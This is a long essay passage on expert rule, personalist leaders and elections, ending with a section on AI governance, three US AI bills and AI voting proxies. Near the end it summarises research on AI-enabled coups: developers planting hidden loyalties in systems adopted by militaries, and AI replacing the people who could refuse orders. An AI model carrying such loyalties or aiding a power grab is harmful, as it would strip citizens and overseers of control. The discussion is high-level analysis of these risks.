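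Elected strongmen don't refute the drift argument, because democracies are numerous enough to produce many strongmen even if each is less likely to produce one than an autocracy is. Suppose the world has 100 democracies and 40 institutionalised autocracies, and they come under personal rule at the yearly rates found with Gandhi and Sumner's measure, 1.3 per cent for democracies and 3.4 per cent for autocracies. The democracies will produce about 1.3 new strongmen a year and the autocracies about 1.4. Nearly half of all new strongmen will then come from democracies, although any one democracy is less than half as likely to produce one as an autocracy is. Elected strongmen do show, however, that holding elections doesn't make a country safe.

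### Leaders who build their own parties

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright think the best early warning is the leader's relationship with his party. A personal party exists mainly to further its leader's career. In *Micro and mass personalism*, Van der Vlist and Veenendaal (2025) give the extreme example of the Dutch Party for Freedom, whose only member is its leader, Geert Wilders.

In *Personalism in Democracies* (2021), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright scored the leaders of the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020 on ten items. Eight concern the leader's career before he took office, such as whether he created the party that backed him, how long he had belonged to an established party, and which local, national or party posts he had held. The other two are experts' ratings of how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government portrays its leader as extraordinary. A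 statistical model much like the one for dictators combines the ten items into a single score. Founding the party and having little experience in an established one are the best indicators of where a leader falls on the scale.

The researchers looked mainly at the past to avoid circular reasoning. If they had scored leaders partly on attacks against judges, it would have been no surprise to find that high scorers damage the courts. Frantz thinks research on populism often has this problem. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat* (2026), she said experts became more likely to call Erdoğan a populist as he did more harm to democracy.

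In Venezuela, two presidents from an established party scored below −1, while Chávez scored 2.55. Rafael Caldera, Chávez's immediate predecessor, scored 1.30 because he had founded a new party to run in 1993. But he left office when his term ended, and Venezuela was still a democracy.

The table compares leaders who founded their own party with leaders whose party chose them.

| Outcome | Leader founded the party | Party chose the leader |
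| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of years with democracy at least 10% below the level the leader inherited | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Share of years in which democracy collapsed | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Share of leaders in office when democracy collapsed | 12.5% | 3.9% |

Founders were about three times as likely as other leaders to be in office when democracy collapsed, but seven out of eight founders were not. Some of the collapses were military coups, so the leader did not cause all of them.

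Founders also tend to win in newer and weaker democracies, which are more likely to fail whoever leads them. Frantz and colleagues therefore compared leaders of the same country and controlled for the level of democracy and the strength of the party system that each inherited. The chance of a steep decline beginning in a given year was just over 1 per cent for leaders with low scores and about 2.2 per cent for those with high scores. If those rates held for eight years in office, the risk would be about 8 per cent for a low scorer and 16 per cent for a high scorer.

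These estimates depend on few cases, because only 27 leaders oversaw a steep decline. They may also overstate how much the party matters. Voters furious with the old parties may elect an outsider and welcome his attacks on the courts, in which case their anger would explain both his election and the attacks.

Still, there is good reason to expect the party to matter. In an established party, ambitious politicians expect their careers to outlast the leader's, and they have worked together long enough to organise against him. In a party the leader created, they usually owe him their seats, which puts them in much the same position as the eight specialists once the chair has appointed their successors.

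Politicians in the leader's party also influence what voters notice. Most people don't have time to work out whether a change to the courts is dangerous, so they listen to politicians they already support. Frantz points out that Conservative politicians in Britain turned on Boris Johnson over parties held during the Covid lockdowns, which showed Conservative voters that something was wrong. After the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, Republican politicians one by one accepted Donald Trump's story of a stolen election, and many of their voters followed.

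Emmanuel Macron is the main exception Frantz discusses. He founded a party with his own initials, but French democracy stayed much as it was. She noticed that he gave senior posts to people with relevant experience, who could safely disagree with him. She isn't sure that this explains the difference, but it fits the theory that a ruler's colleagues restrain him only if they don't depend on him.

### The same process in democracies and autocracies

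If colleagues' independence matters in both kinds of government, it makes sense to study them together. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) do this in their introduction to a special issue of *Democratization*. They argue that personalisation is gradual and need not end in personal rule, and that labels such as "democracy" and "autocracy" hide much of it. They also argue that it happens through distinct mechanisms, and that researchers should study how it affects policy and accountability as well as democracy's survival.

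Bukele has used all three mechanisms named in the title of an earlier article by the same research group, *Personnel Management, Institutional Engineering, and Coercion* (2025). In 2020 he took soldiers into the legislature to press it to approve a loan. After his party won a majority in 2021, it replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and the new judges let him run again. In 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

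A leader can gain power over his colleagues without taking any from the voters. Liberal Currents' *America's Paths to Personalism* quotes the political scientist Xavier Márquez, who defines personalisation as a change in the relationship between a ruler and the political elite. It becomes autocratisation when voters also lose control over the ruler. *From Personalization to Autocratization?*, by Richter, Acheampong and colleagues, examined 32 countries during the pandemic, from 2020 to 2022. Many presidents and prime ministers bypassed the usual checks on their power, but their countries didn't always become less democratic. The pandemic was an unusual test, though, because many people wanted quick decisions and expected the emergency to end.

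### How experts might help a strongman win

So far the experts have had little to do with elected strongmen, but they could indirectly help one win office. A government might hand interest rates to a central bank, limits on borrowing to a court and trade rules to an international body. If voters dislike the results and elect a new government, it tells them that it can't change these policies. After a few such elections, a candidate who promises to take back control may do well, and he can present any judge or official who resists him as an enemy of the voters.

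Chatham House suggests that populism is partly a reaction to European governments moving powers out of national legislatures, which left voters unable to change economic policy by changing the government. In Greece, for example, 61 per cent of voters rejected foreign creditors' proposed bailout terms in a July 2015 referendum. About a week later, the government accepted terms at least as harsh.

This argument applies to weak technocracy, which the drift argument mostly doesn't cover. Nobody expects the chair of Blinder's tax authority to become a dictator, but resentment of the authority might lead voters to elect one.

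The idea that government by experts leads to strongman rule fits some cases better than others. In Hungary, Gordon Bajnai, a businessman with no party, was prime minister for a year before Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, and Bajnai cut spending under an international loan programme. But Orbán's party had been far ahead in the polls since 2006, when a recording showed the previous prime minister admitting to lying about the economy. Unelected experts were hardly the problem in El Salvador, where, as Frantz describes it, voters were sick of two parties that had let gangs take over their neighbourhoods.

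### Delegation as insurance

In ProMarket, the economist Gabriele Gratton and the political scientist Jacob Edenhofer summarise their model of why majorities give power to experts and later take it back. To give the experts every advantage, they assume that experts maximise total welfare and leave aside the difficulty of comparing one person's gains with another's.

Suppose 60 voters each get a benefit of 11 from policy A and 10 from policy B, while 40 voters get nothing from A and 10 each from B. The majority votes for A, although experts would choose B because its total benefit is 1,000 rather than 660. Each of the 60 loses 1 if experts decide, but they still have a reason to let experts do so: they may be in the minority next time, and experts would then protect them.

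In a simplified version with invented numbers, city and country voters compete for power, and each government decides whether elected politicians or experts will make policy in the next term. If politicians make it, the majority gets 11 per head and the minority gets nothing. The experts' policy gives city people 10 per head and country people 5, whoever is in power. A majority with a chance *m* of still being the majority next term can expect 11*m* per head from majority rule. A city majority will therefore delegate to experts if *m* is below 10/11, or 91 per cent, and a country majority only if *m* is below 5/11, or 45 per cent.

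| Chance of staying in the majority | Expected benefit from majority rule | City majority (10 from experts) | Country majority (5 from experts) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3.3 | Delegates | Delegates | Stable delegation |
| 60% | 6.6 | Delegates | Takes power back | Cycles |
| 95% | 10.5 | Keeps power | Keeps power | Stable majority rule |

These are the three outcomes that Gratton and Edenhofer describe. Everyone wants insurance when majorities are short-lived, and nobody does when they are secure. When majorities are somewhere in between, city governments keep creating expert bodies and country governments keep abolishing them. If the experts had given each group 10, both groups would have made the same choice in every row, and there would have been no cycle.

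The delegated issue must also still matter at the next election, because otherwise nobody needs insurance against losing the argument over it.

In this model, experts can lose power even when they govern well, because the policy that is best overall can still disappoint whoever has just won an election. UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw* quotes the two researchers calling technocratic democracies "victims of their own success". Blinder's tax authority would be vulnerable because a tax rule tends to hurt the same people every year, which would give their party a lasting reason to abolish the authority even if its tax code were excellent.

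One case is Germany's "debt brake", a constitutional rule that limits federal borrowing to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Both big parties supported it in 2009. After a strict court ruling in 2023 wrecked the government's budget, the Social Democrats pushed for reform. In March 2025 parliament loosened the rule by the two-thirds majority the constitution requires. So a majority can take power back from an expert institution without a strongman, provided there is a legal way to do it.

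Gratton and Edenhofer worry that in some cases a majority angry with experts may support a leader who also attacks other limits on his power. They think the United States is now in such a cycle, and perhaps most Western democracies are too. They also argue that stronger checks and balances can make things worse, because voters who trust the courts to stop a would-be autocrat may feel safe voting for him.

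Stronger checks could raise the total risk to democracy if they make voters more willing to elect such leaders. Suppose that without strong checks, voters elect three of them over a century, and each has a 10 per cent chance of ending democracy. The chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. If stronger checks cut each leader's chance to 6 per cent but encourage voters to elect six, the total risk rises to 31 per cent. If voters elect only four, it falls to 22 per cent. The result in this example depends on how much more willing voters become to elect such leaders, and nobody has measured that well.

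### Monti and Papademos

In November 2011, during Europe's debt crisis, the economists Lucas Papademos and Mario Monti became prime ministers of Greece and Italy within a week of each other. Papademos had been a vice-president of the European Central Bank, and Monti a European commissioner. The New Statesman complained that "Rule by technocrats has replaced rule by the people" and argued that markets, the International Monetary Fund and the European Commission could now in effect dismiss elected leaders who didn't satisfy them.

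The complaint is partly justified, because neither Greece nor Italy held an election before the change of government, and the creditors left the new governments little choice about spending. But both new prime ministers needed a vote of confidence from an elected parliament. In Greece, Papademos got 255 of 300 votes and governed mostly with ministers from the parties. In Italy, Monti won by 556 to 61 in the lower house, with a cabinet that contained no party politicians.

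Neither Papademos nor Monti tried to stay in office without a mandate. Papademos governed for about six months and left after an election in May 2012. Monti resigned that December, when Silvio Berlusconi's party withdrew its support. He then ran in the February 2013 election, and his coalition won less than 11 per cent of the vote.

These cases don't directly test the drift argument, which concerns experts whom no electorate can remove. But they show that an expert in the top job leaves without resistance when a parliament can dismiss him and an election is due. Italy reversed the order the argument predicts, since Monti, the expert, replaced Berlusconi, who had built his own party.

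The evidence that government by experts leads indirectly to strongmen is mixed. In Greece, the main centre-left party fell from 44 per cent of the vote in 2009 to 13 per cent in May 2012, and a neo-Nazi party entered parliament with 7 per cent. In Italy, the Five Star Movement, which attacked the whole political class, won about a quarter of the vote in 2013. But both countries were in a severe recession, and Greek voters had many reasons to be angry before Papademos took office.

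Italy turned to a technocrat again in 2021, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, formed a government that nearly every party joined. Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy stayed out and won the next election with 26 per cent, up from 4 per cent in 2018. Much of that rise came before Draghi took office, though, and Meloni needed two coalition partners, either of which could bring down her government. The Greek left-wing party that won in 2015 after promising to end austerity was voted out in 2019. Voters in both countries reacted against the governments that had imposed cuts, but neither country ended up with a strongman.

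### Weber's leader and Berkovski's reply

Gratton and Edenhofer treat popular leaders who attack expert institutions as a danger. The German sociologist Max Weber, by contrast, thought that a democracy needed a charismatic elected leader to set the state's aims and control its experts. Writing at the end of the First World War, he argued that officials become the real rulers of a modern state if nobody checks them, because they have professional training, know what is in the files, and can keep it secret. They are good at finding ways to achieve an aim, but their training doesn't tell them which aims the state should pursue.

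The philosopher Sandy Berkovski replies to Weber in *Bureaucrats rule the world, not leaders*. Berkovski argues that to win an election, a candidate has to express what voters already want, so he is not the prophet with new values Weber had in mind. He also can't easily check officials, because almost everything he knows about the state comes from other officials.

Berkovski's example comes from January 1917, when the German navy wanted to starve Britain by sinking merchant ships without warning. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, used trade figures and diplomatic reports to argue that Britain would adapt and the United States would enter the war. The army's high command sided with the navy, and the Kaiser gave way to what looked like superior expertise, but the chancellor turned out to be right.

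This example supports Berkovski only partly. The Kaiser inherited his job, so his case isn't evidence about elected leaders. His advisers also disagreed in front of him, which gave him a real choice. A better judge might have chosen well, but an election gives voters little chance to find out who is a good judge of submarine warfare.

Berkovski concludes that elections can't pick wise leaders but can remove bad ones peacefully, and that officials will have to check each other. But when one official starts to overpower the others, they need someone to appeal to, and an elected parliament is an obvious candidate. Berkovski is also too quick to reject elections as a way to set the government's aims. If no expert can say which values are correct, there is more reason to let voters choose among them.

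Weber's remedy may also put democracy at risk. Klašnja, Hollyer and Titiunik (2023) studied democracies between 1950 and 2020 and found that charismatic leaders were associated with more personal parties and more democratic breakdown. They argue that a party which depends on its leader's appeal has too much to lose by punishing him. In their theory, parties are especially likely to give way to such a leader where democratic institutions are strong, perhaps for the reason Gratton and Edenhofer give, that people feel safe. The association could also arise because countries in trouble are more attracted to charismatic leaders, but it gives no reason to think that charisma protects democracy.

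### Do the same people want experts and strong leaders?

Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*, published in February 2024, seems to be the latest large international survey of opinion on both expert rule and strongman rule. It covered 24 countries. In the median country, 58 per cent thought it would be good for experts rather than elected officials to make decisions, and 26 per cent thought it would be good to have a strong leader who could ignore parliament and the courts. Support for a strong leader had risen in eight countries.

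These averages don't show whether the same people want both. If 58 per cent of a country's citizens like rule by experts and 26 per cent like a strong leader, the two groups might not overlap at all, or everyone who wants a strong leader might want rule by experts too. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 15 per cent of people would hold both.

A 2017 Pew Research Center survey found that a median of 47 per cent supported both representative democracy and at least one undemocratic alternative. That group includes people who favour rule by experts and people who favour military rule. The finding shows that many people don't see these systems as incompatible, but it doesn't show that those who favour experts also want a strongman.

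Support for strongmen and support for experts may have different sources. According to VOA, people with less education, lower incomes or right-wing views were the most likely to favour authoritarian leadership in Pew's data. Support for experts seems to have more to do with distrust of politicians. *Do citizens approve of technocrats?* (Semenova, Dowding and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from 31 European democracies between 1999 and 2021 and found that support for technocrats rose when people thought their government was more corrupt. The state of the economy made no difference.

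Semenova and colleagues also found more support for technocrats in countries that often had them as ministers. If appointing experts tended to provoke a backlash, we would expect less support in those countries. But politicians may appoint more experts where the public already likes them.

In *Techno-Authoritarians and Techno-Populists*, Pilet uses a survey in six European countries to look for people who want experts to decide and also hold authoritarian or populist views. He considers whether they are poor and alienated, or well-off and doubtful that other citizens can vote sensibly.

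The most recent evidence on strong leaders comes from Americas Quarterly's *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (2026), which reports on interviews with 25,282 people in 21 nations across the hemisphere. About 65 per cent of Latin Americans now say that democracy is better than any other system, six points more than in 2023. Yet people who want a president to act without obstacles from courts or opponents are more likely than others to say they support democracy. In El Salvador, Bukele has 83 per cent approval, though most Salvadorans think the country's last authoritarian regime respected civil liberties more than his government does.

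Only 8 per cent of Salvadorans reported being a victim of crime, the lowest rate in the hemisphere, and many Salvadorans evidently judge a government by its results. Defenders of rule by experts do too, but neither group has a ready answer to what happens when the results get worse and the ruler doesn't want to leave.

### When voters can still remove a leader

Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026 after 16 years in power. He had rewritten the constitution and reshaped the judiciary, state media and electoral system, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). But an opposition party could still campaign, officials still counted the votes, and Orbán conceded the same night. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 138 of the 199 seats, helped by electoral rules that gave the largest party extra seats and had favored Orbán for years.

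Magyar used to belong to Orbán's party, and he turned Tisza from a tiny party into a winning one in two years. That is a warning sign by the measure Frantz and her colleagues use. He also has a two-thirds majority, as Orbán did when he changed the constitution. Magyar could use it to restore independent institutions, as he has promised, or to follow Orbán's example.

Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024 did not remove Nicolás Maduro from power. The electoral authority declared him the winner without publishing the results from each polling station. The opposition had collected copies of most of the tally sheets, which showed him losing by about two to one, but the courts and the army backed him, and he began a new term in January 2025.

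Courts and a parliament can check a president between elections, as they did in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol, elected in 2022, declared martial law in December 2024. Members of parliament climbed fences to get past the soldiers and voted it down within hours. They then impeached him, the constitutional court removed him, and voters chose a successor in June 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026), the share of South Koreans satisfied with their democracy rose from 28 per cent in 2025 to 61 per cent in 2026.

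Elections give people a chance to remove a leader, which they wouldn't have under an unelected council. But people lose that chance if the leader controls the courts and the vote count or can jail his opponents. Frantz thinks El Salvador reached this point in 2024. In her view, Bukele would have won a fair election, but the state harassed his opponents so much that they had no reasonable chance of winning.

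She advises voters to act early, as Brazilians did when they voted out Jair Bolsonaro after one term in 2022. But voters, like a dictator's allies, have the best chance of stopping a strongman before most of them can see a reason to.

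## Experts, elections and the control of AI

AI raises three questions about experts and elections. Who should decide how companies develop AI? Could an AI system itself govern as the expert? And could AI let a ruler do without the soldiers, officials and taxpayers who can now refuse to cooperate? Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Someone might want expert regulators to police AI companies, for example, but strongly oppose government by an AI system.

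### Who decides how companies develop AI?

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a paper about the study of disasters that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They complained that the field depended on a "niche belief system championed mainly by an unrepresentative, powerful minority". Many of that minority were effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many effective altruists work on AI. The paper set off an argument within the movement, and some members began to ask whether they had been promoting rule by experts without noticing.

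One member suggested that experts should have more influence when some policies would do far more good than others, and that the public should have more when nobody is sure what is right. These rules of thumb conflict for AI policy, which involves both enormous stakes and great uncertainty. The same member thought experts might do better to persuade the public than to lobby officials, as Nick Bostrom had tried to do in his book *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord in *The Precipice*.

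There is a good case for relying on specialists. Few voters can judge whether a new AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, and poll answers on unfamiliar subjects can change with the wording of the question. Voters may also care too little about people who have no vote. One example from the debate is Britain's cut to foreign aid, which 66 per cent of the public supported in a poll and effective altruists campaigned against.

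One argument against leaving AI to specialists is that many of them have an interest in the outcome because they work for the companies that build it. A company that releases a risky model keeps the profit, while everyone else shares the danger. Another argument is that technical expertise doesn't qualify anyone to decide whose preferences should count. Suppose specialists agree that holding back a model for a year would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by one percentage point, but would also delay medicines that would have saved a million lives. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. A patient waiting for one of the medicines may want the company to release the model, while her healthy neighbour may not want to run the risk.

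A participant who had spent years talking to congressional aides doubted that experts and the public compete for influence. Officials already hear from far more people than they have time for, so an expert who gains influence mostly takes it from other experts and lobbyists. The member who had proposed the rules of thumb found this convincing. It is probably true of regulations that voters never hear about, but AI is no longer obscure. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mention a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

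### Three bills before Congress

Elected politicians can take control of AI without understanding it well by setting up an expert body and telling it what to do. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, is trying to do this. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff calls himself "far from an expert" but argues that Congress made a mistake by letting social media companies regulate themselves and must not repeat it with AI.

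Schiff's MONITOR Act is one of three serious bills on the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of these models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table shows how Hashim and colleagues described them on 4 December 2026, when none had become law.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
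| Main rule | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets | No release without approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stage | Discussion draft | New Senate bill | Revised House bill |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat, still talking to the Republican who co-led the first version |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline two weeks earlier. One of them, Don Beyer, said they were still asking experts and safety leaders for advice on the text, according to the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Specialists are therefore helping to write a law that would give specialists power. This is normal for technical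 legislation, but it makes it important to know who else the sponsors ask.

All three bills are forms of weak technocracy, like Blinder's tax authority. Blinder left the goals to legislators, but the SAFE AI Act would let experts decide something close to a goal. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, to make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Deciding how fast AI should improve means weighing the interests of people like the patient and her neighbour, as well as answering engineering questions. Congress could settle part of this in the law, for instance by stating how much risk is acceptable, and leave CAISI to work out which models exceed that level.

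Setting a technical definition can give someone a lot of power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anyone can check a company against a fixed number, but better training methods may soon produce dangerous models with fewer operations. Letting the regulator change the number would keep the law up to date, but it would also let the regulator decide which companies the law applied to.

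The drift argument has little force against any of these bills, because Congress and the voters would stay in place. But giving the Commerce Secretary the power to block AI models carries a different risk. The president can dismiss the Secretary at any time, unlike a Federal Reserve governor, who has a fixed term. The power would therefore largely be the president's, and he could use it to punish a company that had annoyed him. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that under the July text the Secretary would also choose the regulator's head without a Senate vote, although other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation. The post attributes this to a change of job title between drafts, and the sponsor has since revised the bill.

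Congress could take the power back by passing another law. But a president who wanted to keep it could veto that law, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. Blinder's rule that delegated authority must be retrievable would be easier to satisfy if the power expired after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

None of the bills would override stricter state laws, so state legislatures could still act if the federal regulator did too little. Delay may matter more. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin. The executive is already acting without these bills. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and a White House body has given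 leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Could an AI system be the expert that governs?

A government could go further and let an AI system make the decisions, which would be Plato's proposal with machines in place of philosophers. Dahl objected that no group of people had shown the knowledge that guardians would need. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might have it. But Estlund's objection, "who made you boss?", would apply equally to a machine.

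Rost compares such a system with a central bank, which a legislature can monitor and overrule. A superintelligent system would understand the legislature much better than the legislature understood it.

Rost tests a limited governing role for a superintelligence against six requirements. The system would need a right to its authority, and people would have to be able to hold it accountable, correct it or shut it down, and contest its decisions. Its powers would have to stay within limits, and the arrangement would have to cope with failures. The proposal fails four of these requirements. Better institutions might fix the problems with limits and with coping with failures. The other two problems are harder to fix because citizens couldn't follow the reasons for decisions that affected them and would have no effective way to challenge something permanently more capable than they are.

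Rost also argues that the usual checks would start to fail together. Suppose auditors, judges and legislators each miss one harmful decision in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful decision in 125 gets past all three. If they all miss the same decisions because none of them can understand the system's reasoning, one in five gets past.

This argument is philosophical and uses no data on how citizens would treat a governing AI, because nobody has put one in charge. Rost's test is also strict. A proposal must meet all six requirements, though Rost admits that existing expert bodies don't meet them all perfectly. And people can often check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves. Most patients couldn't design a drug, for example, but a trial can show them whether it works. An AI system that governed by making proposals people could test in this way would be much less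 alarming, although no trial could settle how much the docker's wages should count.

### A ballot or an AI proxy?

A more modest proposal would still base decisions on people's preferences, but use AI to find out what they are. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews experiments with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some models summarised public comments or ran discussions. In one project, a model drew on participants' views about abortion policy to write statements representing them. Of the participants, 84 per cent said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Another project used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict a person's political preferences, so that the model could one day vote in that person's place.

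Defenders of such proxies can point out that a ballot conveys little about a voter's views. Someone with a view on each of 20 yes-or-no questions holds one of about a million possible combinations, but a two-party election offers her only two. This can produce odd results. Suppose five voters each care equally about three issues and vote for the party they agree with on most of them.

| Voter | Taxes | Schools | Housing | Votes for |
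| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| 2 | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| 3 | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| 4 | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 5 | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Majority | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red |

Among five voters, the Red party can beat the Blue party by three votes to two even though most of them prefer Blue's policy on every issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. If each voter had an AI proxy that knew their opinions, the proxies could vote on each issue separately and choose the Blue policy every time. They could also take account of how strongly people felt, and vote every week without taking up people's time. Lazar and Manuali oppose replacing votes with language models, but they think proxies that worked well could surely represent people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and that the experiment is worth running.

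Their main objection is that someone who loses because a language model combined everyone's opinions can't inspect how it did so, whereas someone who loses a vote can see how the count went. Running the model again might also give a different answer. Venezuela's opposition had tally sheets to show that Maduro had lost. If AI proxies had voted instead, on computers that the government controlled, the opposition might have had no records to copy.

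Proxies could avoid part of this problem by casting ordinary votes that anyone could count, which would leave only the question of whether each proxy had voted as its owner wished. But Lazar and Manuali also worry that proxies would freeze people's opinions. Someone who argues with a neighbour about housing may change her mind, and a model trained on last year's survey can't do that for her. Voting issue by issue can also produce one majority for lower taxes and another for higher spending, and somebody still has to reconcile them in a budget. A party, by contrast, offers a whole programme and answers for it at the next election.

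Lazar and Manuali also thought it infeasible, when they wrote, to build proxies that reliably tracked a person's judgements. That objection is likely to become outdated first, since models keep improving. Their other objections would apply even to a perfect proxy, and so would the problem of how to weigh one person's gains against another's.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks people who work on AI tend to misunderstand what democracy is for. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* (2025) summarises his essay with Hahrie Han, which argues that many of them want democracy without the politics. His example is a 2023 programme in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, invited teams to design a "democratic process" for deciding how AI should behave. A representative group would discuss questions such as how a chatbot should describe public figures. The results would not bind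 the company, and the group would not discuss when it should release new models or who should get the money.

Farrell draws on Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation*. A small group that resembles the public can provide information about what the public thinks, as a map does about a landscape. But the public hasn't authorised the group to act for it and can't hold it to account afterwards, when the members may have gone home before most people hear what they decided. Farrell thinks engineers like such groups because making a small model of something large is the kind of problem they know how to solve. He doesn't think most of these engineers are cynical.

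Farrell and Han prefer arguments among people with a stake in the result. One of their examples, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*, is the formula used to decide which American patients get donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to include patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. After a decade, they all reached a compromise that most participants could accept. The example supports Farrell and Han's view of politics, but a regulator could hardly wait a decade before deciding whether to block an AI model.

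Small representative groups can also be part of real decisions. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens discussed abortion and recommended changing the law, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) propose a similar advisory role for AI, which would help people see where they agree but wouldn't make binding decisions. They argue that the will of the people doesn't exist independently of the procedure used to find it, so no machine could just detect it. They mention Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer called Multivac interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country.

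The people in Asimov's story might well get good leaders, but Multivac would be hard to vote out. An AI system that represents everyone's preferences well has the same problem. If a fault or tampering made it represent them badly, people would need some other way to show that they disagreed.

Some of the more promising evidence comes from giving citizens better ways to vote. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook by 59 authors who mostly hope that AI can raise participation and improve representation. One chapter reports on cities that tried fairer voting methods, including Aarau in Switzerland, where citizens still cast the votes themselves. With these methods, more projects won, more voters got something they had chosen, and biases in AI voting assistance did less damage.

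### Would rulers still need other people?

Every ruler in the earlier sections depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In 2024, for example, many of the soldiers sent to South Korea's parliament carried out their orders half-heartedly, which gave members time to vote down martial law.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might build a hidden loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that plans, persuades and hacks much better than anyone else's.

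A coup is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 50, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about 8 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only five people, the chance is about 77 per cent. In Boix and Svolik's terms, a ruler with a machine army that obeyed him could survive even if all his allies rebelled.

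AI might also mean that a dictator no longer has to choose between able advisers and loyal ones, because an AI adviser could be both. But he would have to be sure whom it was loyal to, since a hidden loyalty that helps one person seize power would also threaten every ruler who buys the system.

A broader argument is that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if nobody plans a coup. Governments have given people rights partly because they needed those people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work and the fighting, and governments can tax the companies that own it, people lose much of their bargaining power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, similarly argues that institutions serve people partly because the institutions depend on them.

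The evidence for this is historical, and much of it is indirect. One comparison is with oil states, because a government that lives on oil money needs less from its citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the result with data that followed countries over a longer period. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. This suggests that people can keep their rights after a government stops needing their taxes, if they already have institutions that work. But Norway still needed soldiers, teachers and civil servants. No country has ever been able to dispense with nearly all of its people, so the claims that democracy would end by default and that machines could replace a whole army or civil service are both forecasts.

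The evidence on surveillance is more direct. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can help dictators in the short run, but argue that prediction has a limit that better engineering won't remove. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold, and if the ruler sets it low, he punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, while if he sets it high, he misses real opponents.

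Suppose 10,000 of a country's 100 million adults are plotting against the government. With a low threshold, the system catches 90 per cent of the plotters, or 9,000 people, but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or about a million innocent people. With a high threshold, it flags only one innocent person in 10,000, or about 10,000 people in total, but misses half the plotters, or 5,000 people.

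Anastasopoulos and Lian say that China tightens control at sensitive moments and then suddenly loosens it. Local officials have reason to be too strict because Beijing judges them on preventing unrest, while citizens learn to use coded language or move to private chats. Since 2022, China has required big platforms to register details of algorithms that could influence public opinion and to update those details when the algorithms change. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a sign of a constant struggle over how much error the government can tolerate.

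Their most vivid example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. After almost three years of strict controls, people protested in November 2022 by holding up blank sheets of paper, and the government eased the rules sharply on 7 December. The protests show that heavy control can provoke resistance that is hard to suppress. They are weaker evidence about prediction, because lockdowns that confined whole cities would have angered people even if every algorithm had worked perfectly.

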